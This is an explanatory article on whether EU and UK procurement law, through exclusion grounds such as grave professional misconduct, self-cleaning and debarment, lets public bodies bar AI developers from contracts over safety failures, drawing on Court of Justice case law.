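# Excluding AI developers from public contracts over safety failures: EU and UK procurement law

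## What supplier exclusion is and what counts as an AI safety failure

Supplier exclusion means barring a company from competing for a public contract because of its past conduct or present condition. Public bodies may do this in some cases and must do it for the worst conduct. In the European Union, for example, they must normally exclude a construction firm convicted of corruption for up to five years, unless the firm can prove that it has reformed.

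Public bodies now buy AI models, so these rules also apply to AI developers, the companies that train the models. Neither the EU's nor the UK's list of reasons for exclusion mentions artificial intelligence. Whether a developer's safety failures can exclude it from public contracts therefore depends on general wording that legislators wrote for problems like bribery, cartels and failed deliveries.

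### Where exclusion falls in a procurement

Procurement lawyers call the public buyer a contracting authority. The supplier is the company that bids for or holds the contract (EU texts use "economic operator"). Before any bids arrive, the authority works out what it needs, often talks to companies in the market, estimates the contract's value and publishes a notice inviting bids. Once companies respond, it has to judge three separate matters before it signs a contract.

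Exclusion concerns whether the public sector should deal with a company at all, given its record and situation. Selection concerns the company's capacity to perform the contract. The UK Parliament's *Procurement Act 2023* (2023) calls selection criteria "conditions of participation" and allows an authority to set them only as a proportionate way of ensuring that suppliers have the legal and financial capacity, or the technical ability, to perform the contract. Award concerns the bid's price, its quality and how well it meets the stated requirements.

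Suppose a council wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about local taxes. At selection, the council can ask for evidence that the supplier has the staff and experience to run such a service. At award, it can score the chatbot's error rate and price. When it considers exclusion, it looks at what the company has done elsewhere, perhaps for another customer or in another country.

This division matters for AI safety because award criteria must relate to the subject of the contract. According to the preamble to *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the main EU law on public buying, this requirement rules out criteria about general corporate policy. An authority may not, for instance, insist that bidders have a particular corporate social responsibility policy. The UK Act has a similar requirement. A buyer can therefore give marks for the safety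 of the chatbot on offer, but would struggle to justify marking a bid down because the developer had mishandled the release of another model. Unless such conduct is relevant to technical ability, the buyer would most naturally consider it under the exclusion rules.

The timing of exclusion checks differs between the EU and the UK. In the EU, an authority may award a contract only to a bidder that is not subject to exclusion and that meets the selection criteria. In an open procedure, where anyone may bid, EU law lets the authority read the bids before checking the companies, provided it finishes checking before the award. British authorities running an open procedure must consider exclusion before they decide which bid is best. In a procedure with several rounds, they must decide whether to exclude a supplier before letting it past the first round.

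### Grounds, self-cleaning and debarment

An authority can exclude a supplier only on an exclusion ground, which is a fact about the supplier that the law recognises as a reason for exclusion, so distrust alone is not enough. Van Garsse and de Mars (2016), in *Exclusion and Self-Cleaning in the 2014 Public Sector Directive*, describe the EU grounds as a finite list based on factual findings about the supplier.

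Mandatory grounds require exclusion unless an exception applies. Under Article 57 of the directive, *Exclusion grounds*, the mandatory grounds are final convictions for a short list of crimes, including corruption, fraud, terrorist offences and money laundering, and failure to pay taxes or social security contributions, where a final decision has established it. Most of the UK's mandatory grounds are also criminal convictions, but some, such as certain competition law infringements, do not require a conviction.

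Discretionary grounds let the authority decide whether to exclude a supplier. They cover a wider and vaguer range of conduct, including "grave professional misconduct" in the EU and "professional misconduct" in the UK, and most don't require a conviction. An EU member state may require its authorities to apply a discretionary ground in every case, so the same conduct can lead to mandatory exclusion in one country and a case-by-case decision in another.

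A company with a ground against it can still argue its way back in by self-cleaning, which means taking steps to show that it is reliable again. After a bribery case it might dismiss the managers responsible, compensate the victims and set up an internal audit team. In the EU this works as a defence: if the authority finds the evidence sufficient, it may not exclude. The UK Parliament built the same idea into the test itself. A British authority must ask whether a ground applies and also whether the circumstances behind it are continuing or likely to occur again. If both answers are yes, the company is an "excluded supplier" where the ground is mandatory and an "excludable supplier" where it is discretionary. (The first label is a little misleading. It describes a company that the authority must exclude, whether or not anyone has yet done so.)

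Each contracting authority makes exclusion decisions separately for each procurement, so two authorities can reach different decisions about the same company. The UK also has a centralised alternative called debarment. A government minister who is satisfied that a supplier is excluded or excludable can add it to a public debarment list, which every contracting authority must check. Authorities must then exclude the supplier for most entries on a mandatory ground, and may exclude it for entries on a discretionary ground.

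### Why the law treats exclusion as protection

Losing access to public contracts can hurt a company badly, and from the company's side it may well feel like a penalty. Governments present it differently. According to the Welsh Government's *Guidance* (2026) on exclusions, the regime is "not intended to be a punishment" and does not exist to deter suppliers either. The UK Government's *Guidance* (2024) has the same wording. On this account exclusion protects the buyer, and the public behind the buyer, against five risks:

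- that the supplier will fail to deliver
- that the procurement cannot run fairly and lawfully
- that the public will lose confidence in the honesty of those who deliver public contracts
- that the supplier will cost the taxpayer extra
- that the supplier will endanger the public, the environment, national security or employees' rights.

The last of these is broad enough to cover many concerns about AI, but the five risks only explain why the grounds exist. An authority that sees a danger to the public still has to find a ground in the Act that applies.

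Several features of the UK system follow from this reasoning. Authorities generally may not rely on events more than five years old, because old events are a poor guide to present risk. They may not adopt a policy of always excluding suppliers on a particular ground. They can also consider whether the risk would arise in the contract at hand. The Welsh Government gives the example of an IT support buyer that keeps a supplier despite environmental misconduct in the supplier's overseas operations in a different sector.

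EU law emphasises reliability. In a dispute between Delta, a Romanian construction company, and the state road-building authority, the Court of Justice of the European Union quoted the preamble to the procurement directive, which says that authorities should be able to exclude operators "which have proven unreliable".

Exclusion also has aims beyond protection. Van Garsse and de Mars add that it supports fair competition, since a company that ignores the law may gain an unfair advantage over rivals that obey it. They also agree with another procurement scholar, H. Priess, that the newer mandatory grounds on terrorism and human trafficking exist more to promote general EU goals than to serve any purchasing aim. In separate guidance on debarment, the Welsh Government says one aim is to "incentivise" suppliers towards excellent compliance, which is hard to distinguish from deterrence.

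Still, given the official purpose, an authority has to judge what the developer is likely to do next, not how much punishment it deserves. It may therefore decide not to exclude a developer that has thoroughly put right a grave failure, but exclude one whose lesser failure is still going on.

### Which law applies where

In EU member states, the starting point is Directive 2014/24/EU, which applies only to contracts at or above certain values. Governments must write a directive into their own law, so a supplier in Spain or Germany is subject to a national version of the rules. These versions differ because each state, for example, sets its own maximum exclusion period within the directive's limits and decides which discretionary grounds for exclusion to make mandatory.

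On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2014 directive with a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. The directive remains the law for now.

The UK's Procurement Act 2023 took effect on 24 February 2025. It governs procurement by contracting authorities in England, Wales and Northern Ireland (law firm DWF, *Understanding the Scottish cross-border public procurement regulations*, 2026), and it also applies only above set contract values. The Act entirely exempts the Security Service (MI5), the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of research. Its exclusion rules therefore do not affect which AI models the intelligence agencies buy for themselves.

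Scotland has separate rules for "devolved Scottish authorities", which are bodies whose functions relate only to Scotland and are not wholly reserved to the UK Parliament, such as the Scottish Government and Scottish local councils. The UK Parliament kept the Public Contracts (Scotland) Regulations 2015 in place for these bodies. The regulations follow the EU directive closely, and the Scottish Government's *Public procurement* (2026), a policy note on human rights, confirms that Scottish bodies still apply the EU test of "grave professional misconduct".

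Scottish councils often buy technology through a framework, a standing agreement that lets many public bodies order from approved suppliers on set terms. According to DWF, if a body such as the UK's Crown Commercial Service set up the framework, the council must follow most of the relevant provisions of the 2023 Act instead of the Scottish procurement rules.

### How public bodies come to use an AI model

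Exclusion rules apply first to the company that bids for the contract. The AI developer is often not the bidder, so it matters how a model reaches the public body that uses it.

The European Parliament's archive uses Claude, a family of models from the US developer Anthropic. Campaigners who asked about the arrangement learned that the Parliament has no direct contract for Claude, according to *How not to deploy generative AI* by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL). The Parliament uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, under a contract between the European Commission and Amazon. The Commission had no contract with Anthropic for generative AI either.

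The Parliament has since planned an AI hub for its members and staff that combines externally hosted services with models run on its own systems. The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI* lists ChatGPT and Claude among the external services, and Meta's Llama and Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, among the models the Parliament runs itself. Developers of models like these publish them for others to download, so a public body that runs one itself may never deal with the developer. The Commission's translation department went further in July 2026 by releasing its own language model, which it built on Mixtral, an open model from Mistral (Slator, 2026).

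Developers and public bodies also deal with each other directly. In May 2026 a Commission spokesman confirmed talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over access to their models, according to Statement's *Brussels Negotiates AI Access with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The talks were not about a purchase, and those with Anthropic had not yet reached the question of access.

All of these examples come from EU institutions, which spend EU budget money under their own rules and have their own Early Detection and Exclusion System (EDES). A ministry in Paris or a council in Leeds can use the same routes, and can also acquire a model indirectly, which is easy to overlook. For example, a council might license casework software from a specialist firm that has built a developer's language model into its product. The council's contract would be with the software firm, and the people who signed it might not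 know whose model it used.

### Five kinds of AI safety failure

A model that does badly in a safety test is not in itself a failure by its developer. Finding dangerous behaviour before release is what such tests are for. The conduct that could raise a question of exclusion falls into five kinds, each with an invented illustration:

1. Breach of binding AI law. A developer puts a model on the EU market without the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires.
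2. Breach of a voluntary commitment. A developer promises in its safety framework, the published account of how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them, to check every new model for help with biological weapons, and then releases one unchecked.
3. False safety assurance. A developer tells customers that outside experts have tested its model when none have.
4. Harmful incident. A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to large numbers of people, and some of them come to harm.
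5. Unsafe performance of a public contract. A supplier's model wrongly flags thousands of benefit claimants as suspected fraudsters, and the supplier leaves it running after the agency complains.

One episode can involve several kinds of failure. A developer might skip a test that both the law and its own framework called for and tell a ministry that it had done the test, and the model might then cause harm while the ministry is using it.

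These kinds of failure differ most in the evidence a buyer is likely to have. For a breach of AI law, there may be a regulator's decision the buyer can read. If a public contract went badly, the agency that suffered it has its own files. A broken promise is harder to prove because there is usually no outside body to rule on whether a developer kept to a voluntary framework, so a procurement officer would have to work that out from public documents and press reports. After an incident, it may be unclear whether the developer was at fault, even if the harm is obvious.

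## The EU grounds for exclusion, chiefly grave professional misconduct

An EU authority can exclude an AI developer over a safety failure only if the failure falls under a ground in Article 57 of the 2014 directive. The article lists six types of crime, unpaid taxes and social security contributions, and nine discretionary grounds. Grave professional misconduct, in Article 57(4)(c), is the ground most likely to cover a safety failure, because the others concern particular crimes, fields of law or dealings with public buyers.

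### A closed list

The six types of crime are participation in a criminal organisation, corruption, fraud, terrorist offences, money laundering, and child labour or other human trafficking. The convicted party may be the company itself, a member of its board or management, or anyone with the power to represent or control it.

A developer could ignore a regulator, release a dangerous model and cause serious harm without committing any of these crimes. Fraud is the most likely to apply, but the directive defines it narrowly, using the definition in a convention on protecting the EU's own financial interests. A company convicted of faking safety tests to obtain an EU research grant might face mandatory exclusion, but a conviction for deceiving private investors with the same tests would not trigger it.

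The discretionary grounds cover more ground:

| Point in Article 57(4) | Situation of the supplier |
|---|---|
| (a) | Breach of environmental, social or labour law |
| (b) | Bankruptcy, insolvency or a similar condition |
| (c) | Grave professional misconduct that makes its integrity questionable |
| (d) | Agreements with other suppliers aimed at distorting competition |
| (e) | A conflict of interest that milder measures cannot remedy |
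| (f) | A distortion of competition because the supplier helped prepare the procurement, which milder measures cannot remedy |
| (g) | Significant or persistent deficiencies under an earlier public contract, followed by a sanction |
| (h) | Serious misrepresentation or withheld information in the checks on exclusion and selection |
| (i) | Undue influence on the authority, attempts to obtain confidential information, or negligently misleading information |

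An authority cannot add a tenth ground because it finds a company's conduct alarming. The Court of Justice has accepted one qualification, in a German case about bus services. According to the law firm De Bandt, the same person had prepared the bids of two bus operators, and the buyer excluded both. The operators argued that the list in Article 57(4) is exhaustive, so the buyer could not rely on the general principle of equal treatment. As the title of Bird & Bird's *The principle of equal treatment may also constitute a ground for exclusion* indicates, the court accepted that the principle may justify exclusion. The case concerned bids that were not independent of each other, which has little to do with a company's safety record.

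The list gives much weaker protection to suppliers from some countries outside the EU. In October 2024 the court ruled on a Turkish company's challenge to the award of a Croatian railway contract. *Court of Justice interprets EU rules on award of public contracts*, from Agence Europe, reports the court's ruling that companies from countries outside the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement cannot rely on the equal treatment that the EU directives provide. A March 2025 judgment, available from the online law library BAILII, took the same approach to a Chinese train maker bidding in Romania. The United States has joined the agreement and China has not. An authority may therefore be able to turn away a Chinese AI developer that bids in its own name without proving any ground, but it would generally need a ground to exclude an American one.

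### What makes misconduct "professional"

The directive does not define grave professional misconduct, as Mbah observes in a paper on how courts have read the phrase. The best guide in the text is recital 101, a numbered paragraph of the preamble, which gives violations of environmental and social obligations, competition rules and intellectual property rights as examples. The words "for instance" and "such as" show that other kinds of violation can count.

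The working definition of grave professional misconduct comes from *Forposta*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2012 under the previous procurement directive. The Polish postal operator, Poczta Polska, had chosen two companies to deliver parcels and then refused to sign with them. Polish law required it to exclude any company whose earlier contract with it had ended early because of circumstances for which the company was responsible. The court had to decide whether this rule fell within the EU ground.

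In *Forposta*, the Court of Justice held that "professional misconduct" covers all wrongful conduct that affects a company's professional credibility, not only breaches of a profession's ethical rules. This matters because most suppliers have no professional code in the strict sense. A software company, unlike a lawyer, usually has no professional body to answer to. CEE Legal Matters' *Grave professional misconduct as exclusion*, a note on Austrian law, reads the judgment the same way and gives labour law offences as an example. It adds that an authority can use this ground without a criminal judgment.

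*Forposta* interpreted an older directive, but its reasoning still applies. In *Meca Srl v Comune di Napoli* (2019), the Court of Justice found the 2014 grounds worded similarly enough to the old ones that it could draw on the earlier case law.

### Gravity, fault and integrity

*Forposta* widened the definition of misconduct but made its gravity harder to prove. The court held that grave misconduct normally means conduct that shows wrongful intent or negligence of a certain gravity. Poor performance of a contract may show a company's limited competence, but it does not automatically amount to grave misconduct. The Polish rule failed partly because a company can be "responsible" for circumstances in the contractual sense without having done anything very wrong, and the rule left the buyer no room to consider what the company had actually done.

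Harm alone does not establish grave professional misconduct. Suppose two caterers serve the same contaminated meat and their customers become equally ill. One caterer had ignored a broken refrigerator for weeks, while the other had relied on a certificate that nobody could reasonably have recognised as forged. Only the first looks guilty of grave misconduct.

Under Recital 101, exclusion should also be proportionate. Minor irregularities should lead to exclusion only in exceptional circumstances, although repeated ones can raise enough doubt about a company's reliability to justify it. An authority can therefore build a case from small breaches if it can show a pattern of them.

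The last element is integrity. The 2004 directive required only that the company had been guilty of grave professional misconduct. The 2014 directive added the words "which renders its integrity questionable", without explaining how much they add to the test. According to the recital, grave misconduct "can" have this effect, which suggests it doesn't always. It is safest for an authority to assume that it should explain why the conduct makes this company hard to trust.

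The contracting authority does not have to show that the company lacks skill. Under the same recital, a company may be unsuitable even when it has all the technical and financial capacity the contract needs, so an excellent engineering record is not a defence against exclusion on this ground.

### How competition infringements came to count

Most companies that break a regulation have not broken a professional code or committed a crime. The closest precedent for treating such a breach as professional misconduct comes from competition law.

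In December 2006 the Hungarian competition authority fined the insurer Generali-Providencia over its agreements with car dealerships. Five years later the Hungarian tax authority advertised an insurance contract. The conditions let it exclude any company with a business-related infringement that a court had confirmed within the past five years. Generali bid, and the tax authority excluded it. The Hungarian court that heard Generali's challenge was unsure whether a competition infringement affected a company's professional credibility.

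The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Tenth Chamber), 18 December 2014* addressed that doubt in a single paragraph, repeating the *Forposta* definition and concluding that a competition infringement is a cause for exclusion, particularly where it led to a fine.

The court's reasoning is thin, since it did not examine how serious Generali's infringement was or whether it was deliberate. The contract also appeared too small for the directive to apply, so the court was formally applying the EU treaty's rules on free movement. It reasoned that if the directive allowed exclusion for large contracts, exclusion must be even easier to justify for small ones.

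In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of Consorzio Nazionale Servizi, an Italian consortium that the national competition authority had penalised for joining a cartel aimed at another procurement. Blake Morgan's *ECJ provides guidance on the grave professional misconduct discretionary exclusion* explains that the court, unlike the Italian courts before it, held that a competition infringement was grave professional misconduct, particularly if it had led to a fine. But the buyer could not automatically exclude a company because of such a finding. It had to assess the company and the circumstances individually.

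Under the 2014 directive, competition infringements can lead to exclusion on two grounds. Recital 101 lists them as a form of grave professional misconduct, and Article 57(4)(d) separately covers agreements that distort competition. The standard of proof under Article 57(4)(d) is low, since the authority needs only "sufficiently plausible indications" of an agreement. Article 57(4) has no similar ground for breaches of other kinds of business regulation, so an authority has to rely on point (c), grave professional misconduct, and demonstrate that misconduct.

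The competition cases are a useful model for other fields. In them, a specialist regulator investigates a company, finds a breach and imposes a fine, and a public buyer later treats the breach as evidence that the company is unreliable. The *Forposta* definition does not limit these steps to competition law.

A supplier resisting the comparison could argue that recital 101 names competition rules but not the rules the supplier has broken. It could also argue, less persuasively, that cartels are special because they raise the prices that public buyers pay. That argument fits the Italian consortium better than Generali, whose agreements were with car dealers and had no apparent connection with public contracts. The court still treated Generali's infringement as a cause for exclusion.

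### Proof "by appropriate means"

Under Article 57(4)(c), the authority must be able to demonstrate the misconduct "by appropriate means", which the directive does not define. Recital 101 allows an authority to find grave professional misconduct before there has been a final decision on a mandatory exclusion ground, but the authority will be responsible for the consequences if it is wrong.

The Court of Justice considered the limits of this freedom in *Meca*, a case about school meals in Naples. In May 2017 the city ended its catering contract with Sirio after a food poisoning case at a school. A regional environmental agency had confirmed coliform bacteria in stored food samples. Sirio challenged the termination in court, then bid for the following year's contract and declared both the termination and the lawsuit.

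Naples let Sirio take part and eventually awarded it a contract because the city believed it had no choice. Under Italian law, as the Italian courts had interpreted it, a buyer could not hold an early termination against a bidder while the bidder's challenge to it was pending. Meca, a rival caterer that had taken over the earlier contract, objected.

The Court of Justice held that EU law does not permit such a rule. Under it, a company could stop the contracting authority from judging its conduct simply by filing a lawsuit, even if that conduct had been bad enough to justify ending the contract. Under the directive, only the contracting authority assesses bidders, and it may exclude one at any time during the procedure without waiting for a court judgment. The court added that an authority automatically bound by another body's assessment would struggle to apply the principle of proportionality.

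The judgment required Italian law to let Naples decide for itself whether to exclude Sirio. A supplier that appeals against a termination therefore cannot rely on the appeal alone to keep the termination out of the next buyer's assessment.

### Regulators' findings and the authority's own judgment

The court returned to the question in a case about Infraestruturas de Portugal, the Portuguese rail infrastructure company. A German law reporter published the ruling under the headline *Entscheidung über (Un-)Zuverlässigkeit muss begründet werden!* (2023), which means "a decision on (un)reliability must give reasons".

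On 12 June 2019 the Portuguese competition authority fined Futrifer, a railway supplier, for breaking competition law in rail maintenance procurements in 2014 and 2015. About six weeks later Infraestruturas de Portugal awarded Futrifer a contract for creosote-treated wooden sleepers, at a base price of nearly €3 million, and Toscca, a losing bidder, sued.

Under Portuguese law, the buyer could exclude a bidder for anticompetitive conduct in the procurement at hand. For earlier conduct, only the competition authority could impose a ban, as a penalty on top of a fine. The buyer had to obey any such ban and could not exclude the company without one.

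The Court of Justice rejected both parts of this arrangement. A member state may not limit the ground to conduct in the current procurement, because earlier conduct can also cast doubt on a company's integrity and reliability. It also may not give a competition authority the sole power to decide on exclusion.

Where the law provides a special procedure for a regulator to investigate infringements, the buyer must in principle rely on the outcome when it weighs the evidence. A decision finding an infringement and imposing a fine can carry particular weight. Without such a decision, the buyer can still make its own assessment and is not excused from doing so.

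These statements are in slight tension, and the Portuguese court's own summary of the case gives more weight to the regulator. When the dispute returned to Portugal, the Supremo Tribunal Administrativo (2024), the country's highest administrative court, held that the buyer must form an independent, reasoned judgment about the bidder's reliability, and that this judgment should rest on the infringement proceedings that the competent authority had concluded. In practice, the regulator will usually establish the facts, and the buyer will decide what they mean for the contract. A buyer may legally act before any regulator has finished its work, but it will have to prove much more by itself.

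In the Portuguese case, the court also held that member states must include all the discretionary grounds in their law, and may either allow or require authorities to apply them. Earlier judgments, including *Meca*, had indicated that states could leave some out.

The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells criticises this as a U-turn in *Transposing Directives no longer so discretionary!*, arguing that the court has in effect given public bodies an individual right, enforceable against their own state, to refuse companies they consider unreliable. On this reading, an authority in a country that had centralised exclusion decisions could set the national rules aside and apply the directive directly. Sanchez-Graells thinks the court treats contracting authorities too much as independent agents, when they are part of the state. The court could, in this view, have reached the same result by finding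 that Portugal had transposed the ground badly.

Whether or not that criticism is right, the ruling means that no member state can lawfully stop its authorities from excluding bidders for grave professional misconduct.

### Different answers on the same facts

EU law requires each authority to make its own assessment, so some inconsistency is unavoidable. Two authorities may agree from the same regulator's decision that a company broke the law, but disagree on whether the breach was grave, whether it casts doubt on the company's integrity or whether exclusion would be proportionate. A tax office buying fraud detection software might take a data breach more seriously than a parks department buying a booking system. Both decisions may be lawful if each authority has examined the circumstances and given its reasons.

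Portugal's arrangement would have produced more uniform results, but the court ruled it out because it took the decision away from the buyer.

If an authority finds that a discretionary ground applies but keeps the company in the competition, it must give reasons, which it may put in the final award decision. The court's reason for this duty, as quoted by LexBlog, is that the choice "affects the legal situation of all of the other economic operators". A competitor with an interest in the contract must be able to challenge even a tacit refusal to exclude.

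This gives rivals a direct role in enforcement. Both *Meca* and the Portuguese case began with a rival complaining that the authority had been too lenient. A company that loses a contract to a competitor with a bad record has a reason to raise that record and a right to have the authority's decision reviewed. An authority that would rather avoid the subject may therefore have to deal with it in court.

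### Breaches of environmental, social and labour law

Four other discretionary grounds might cover conduct that an authority would struggle to call grave professional misconduct. The first, in Article 57(4)(a), applies where the authority can demonstrate by any appropriate means that a supplier has violated the obligations in Article 18(2). Article 18(2) requires member states to ensure that suppliers performing public contracts comply with environmental, social and labour law. These obligations may come from EU law, national law, collective agreements or the international treaties in Annex X of the directive. The annex lists eight International Labour Organization conventions, on subjects such as forced labour and trade union rights, and environmental treaties on subjects such as hazardous waste and the ozone layer.

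This ground is attractive to authorities because it is simple. The text requires a violation and does not mention gravity or integrity, though the authority must still act proportionately. In a 2020 case involving the Italian telecoms company Tim, for example, a proposed subcontractor had allegedly not complied with rules on employing disabled people, and nobody had to decide whether this breached professional standards.

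Article 18(2) covers three fields of law, and the safety of AI models is not one of them. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, ten years after the directive, mainly as an internal market law. The Act regulates how companies develop, sell and use AI systems, much as other EU laws regulate machinery or medical devices. Legislators did not add it to Article 18(2), which also leaves out general product safety law.

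Some conduct involving AI could still qualify if it also breaks a law in one of the three fields. For example, an employer whose recruitment software illegally rejects older applicants has breached employment equality law. But the ground would then apply because of the discrimination, and it would not cover a developer that had only skipped its safety tests.

### Failures under earlier public contracts

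Article 57(4)(g) concerns what a supplier did for a previous public customer. The authority has to establish four things:

- The supplier showed significant or persistent deficiencies.
- They concerned a substantive requirement.
- The requirement belonged to an earlier public contract, a contract with a utility or similar "contracting entity", or a concession.
- The deficiencies led to early termination, damages or a comparable sanction.

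Examples of serious deficiencies in Recital 101 include a failure to deliver, shortcomings that make a product or service unusable for its intended purpose, and misbehaviour that casts serious doubt on a supplier's reliability. The Naples food poisoning case concerned both this ground and professional misconduct.

The Romanian case *Delta Antrepriză de Construcţii şi Montaj 93 SA v Compania Naţională* (2019) shows that a bidder can be excluded even if its earlier work was not defective. In 2014 the municipality of Râmnicu Vâlcea hired a consortium that included Delta to restore and modernise a leisure facility, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Poor performance and exclusion of bidders*. The municipality ended the contract early because part of the work had been subcontracted without its consent. The state road company later excluded Delta from a separate procurement because of that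 termination.

The Court of Justice held that unauthorised subcontracting could count as a significant deficiency. But the road company had to investigate the episode and decide for itself whether it destroyed the trust it needed to have in Delta, rather than simply adopt the municipality's view. It also had to give Delta a chance to show what it had put right since.

This reasoning could apply to a supplier whose product works. If a contract forbids the supplier to change an important component without approval, or to pass data to a third party, breaking that term may count as a deficiency even if the customer notices no drop in quality. The term must be substantive, and the earlier customer must have included it in the contract.

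Unlike grave professional misconduct, point (g) does not require the authority to prove intent or serious negligence, but it does require a sanction. If a dissatisfied public customer lets a contract expire or agrees to end it amicably, later buyers cannot rely on this ground. Nor can they rely on it when a dissatisfied private company ends its contract, since contracts between private businesses do not normally count. A later buyer would have to treat either episode as professional misconduct and meet the higher burden.

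### Misleading the authority

Article 57(4)(h) is aimed at suppliers that mislead the authority during the procurement. It covers a supplier that makes serious misrepresentations in the information the authority needs to check the exclusion grounds and selection criteria, withholds that information, or cannot produce the supporting documents.

Bidders usually begin by completing a standard self-declaration form, the European Single Procurement Document, which includes a question about grave professional misconduct. After *Delta*, a company with past problems should be wary of answering "no" merely because it considers them unimportant. Blake Morgan's *Guidance on the meaning of the significant or persistent deficiencies discretionary exclusion* concludes from the case that bidders must disclose any events that could meet an exclusion ground. The authority then decides whether they do.

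Concealment can therefore do more damage than the original event. A company that discloses and explains a regulator's fine might persuade the authority that the misconduct was not grave. If it hides the fine and the authority finds out, it may also face exclusion under point (h), and the authority will have another reason to doubt its honesty. Sirio, in Naples, avoided this problem by declaring its terminated contract.

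Point (h) covers only information about exclusion and selection, so it may not cover a false statement in the product description that the authority scores. Article 57(4)(i) partly fills this gap because it applies to misleading information that a supplier provides negligently and that may materially influence a decision on exclusion, selection or award. An inflated accuracy figure or an invented safety certificate in a technical proposal would fit more naturally under point (i), and the authority would not have to prove that the bidder meant to deceive.

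Both grounds cover what a supplier tells the authority during a procurement. A company that makes false claims to the public, investors or private customers has not misled the authority in this sense, unless it repeats the claims in its bid. To exclude it for the original statements, an authority would have to show grave professional misconduct under point (c).

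## Self-cleaning and time limits in EU law

Once an authority has shown that an exclusion ground applies, Article 57(6) of the directive lets the supplier avoid exclusion by proving that it has reformed ("self-cleaning"). If it can't, Article 57(7) limits how long the exclusion may last. The Commission's proposed regulation would restrict self-cleaning, but the 2014 rules apply for now.

### What the supplier has to prove

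Self-cleaning is open to suppliers facing any of the criminal or discretionary grounds. (A supplier with unpaid taxes has a simpler remedy, which is to pay them or agree a binding plan to do so.) According to the text of *Exclusion grounds*, the supplier must prove that it has:

- paid compensation for any damage its offence or misconduct caused, or undertaken to pay it
- clarified the facts and circumstances comprehensively by actively collaborating with the investigating authorities
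- taken concrete technical, organisational and personnel measures that are appropriate to prevent further offences or misconduct.

A supplier can promise to pay compensation later, but its preventive measures must be in place by the time the authority assesses them. Recital 102 of the directive gives examples of these measures: cutting ties with the people or organisations involved in the misconduct, reorganising staff, setting up reporting and control systems, creating an internal audit structure, and adopting internal rules on liability and compensation.

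It is less clear whether every supplier must meet all three requirements. Moccia (2021), in *Striking a balance between EU competition law and public procurement law*, reports that an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, considered them all mandatory. The European Commission's 2021 notice on collusion between bidders is less strict, requiring a supplier to prove only the measures that apply to its case. A supplier need not show that it has paid damages if nobody has made a claim, and staff changes may sometimes be enough without technical or organisational measures. The notice is guidance about cartels, so applying it to other misconduct means arguing by analogy.

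The authority has to demonstrate the misconduct, but the supplier has to prove that it is reliable again. Its self-cleaning claim fails if its evidence leaves the authority with a reasonable doubt. The authority must weigh the supplier's measures against the gravity and particular circumstances of the misconduct. A new checklist might be an adequate response to one carelessly prepared document, but it is unlikely to be enough for a scheme to hide test results.

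If the authority finds the measures insufficient, it must give the supplier its reasons. It cannot exclude a supplier whose measures are sufficient, even in a country that has made the ground for exclusion mandatory.

### When the supplier must offer its evidence

A company may not know that it has anything to prove until it receives the letter excluding it.

In 2016 two Belgian contractors, RTS infra and Norré-Behaegel, bid together to remodel a road junction at De Pinte in East Flanders. The Flemish Region excluded them over serious and repeated breaches of earlier contracts with the same authority. The contractors argued that the Region should first have let them defend themselves and show what they had put right. The Region, relying on a Belgian law that had not yet come into force, replied that suppliers had to volunteer such evidence.

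The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 14 January 2021* (2021) explains that the directive does not specify when suppliers must submit self-cleaning evidence, so they can in principle do so at any stage before the award decision. A member state may require the evidence with the bid, but only if national rules impose this duty clearly, precisely and unequivocally and the tender documents alert bidders to it. Neither condition was met in the Belgian case, so the contractors could reasonably expect an invitation to present their evidence, although they still had to disclose the misconduct itself.

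The Court of Justice based part of this on the right to be heard, which applies whenever an authority intends to make a decision that will harm someone. It also held that Article 57(6) has direct effect, so a supplier can rely on it in a national court even if the government has failed to write it into national law.

The Belgian court that referred the case worried that bidders would be reluctant to accuse themselves by listing failures that an authority might or might not consider grave. An AI developer could well share that reluctance, since it may be unsure whether releasing a model too early counts as misconduct. But bidders must disclose such events anyway, so the developer would be safest describing its self-cleaning measures at the same time, in the space the EU's standard self-declaration form provides.

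### How far the supplier must cooperate with the buyer

Article 57(6) refers to "investigating authorities", which naturally means regulators and prosecutors. A buyer may also want the developer to explain the failure, particularly if it harmed the buyer.

Vossloh Laeis, a German company, took part in a cartel in rails and switches between 2001 and 2011. The German competition authority fined it just under €3.5 million in 2016 (Sanchez-Graells, *Litigation in Spanish railroad electrification cartel highlights further inadequacies of regulation*). Stadtwerke München, Munich's municipal utility, was among the cartel's victims. It sued for damages and removed Vossloh Laeis from its list of approved suppliers.

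Vossloh Laeis argued that it had reorganised, made personnel changes and would compensate the victims. The utility was not persuaded. Until 2016, the company had denied to the utility that it took part in the cartel. It also refused to hand over the decision imposing the fine, because it believed cooperating with the competition authority was enough.

In October 2018 the Court of Justice ruled largely in the buyer's favour. VBK's *Criminal offence or professional error can continue to haunt you* (2018) explains that national law may require a supplier to cooperate with the buyer as well as the investigator, but only as far as strictly necessary for the buyer's assessment. Moccia reads the judgment more broadly, as making the buyer itself an "investigating authority". This reading does not fit well with a ruling about what national law may require.

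The buyer could demand the decision imposing the fine, even though it might help the buyer sue the company. But if the decision reduced the company's penalty for cooperating, it should in principle be enough to prove that the company clarified the facts, according to the court as quoted in the Commission's notice. Moccia says the court left some practical matters open, including whether the buyer is entitled to the confidential version of the decision.

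An AI developer could face the same difficulty after an incident that harmed a public customer. Documents it gives a ministry to regain trust might later support the ministry's claim for damages. If it withholds them, the ministry may conclude that the developer has not clarified the facts. The "strictly necessary" limit offers some protection. A ministry could probably ask for a regulator's decision and the findings of an internal inquiry, but it would struggle to justify demanding the model itself or all the training records.

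### The maximum periods and what starts the clock

Each member state sets its own maximum exclusion periods for suppliers that have not shown that they are reliable again. Article 57(7) limits these periods to five years from the date of final conviction for the criminal grounds and three years from "the date of the relevant event" for the discretionary grounds. These limits do not apply where a final judgment has set the period, and the Commission's notice accepts that such a period may be longer.

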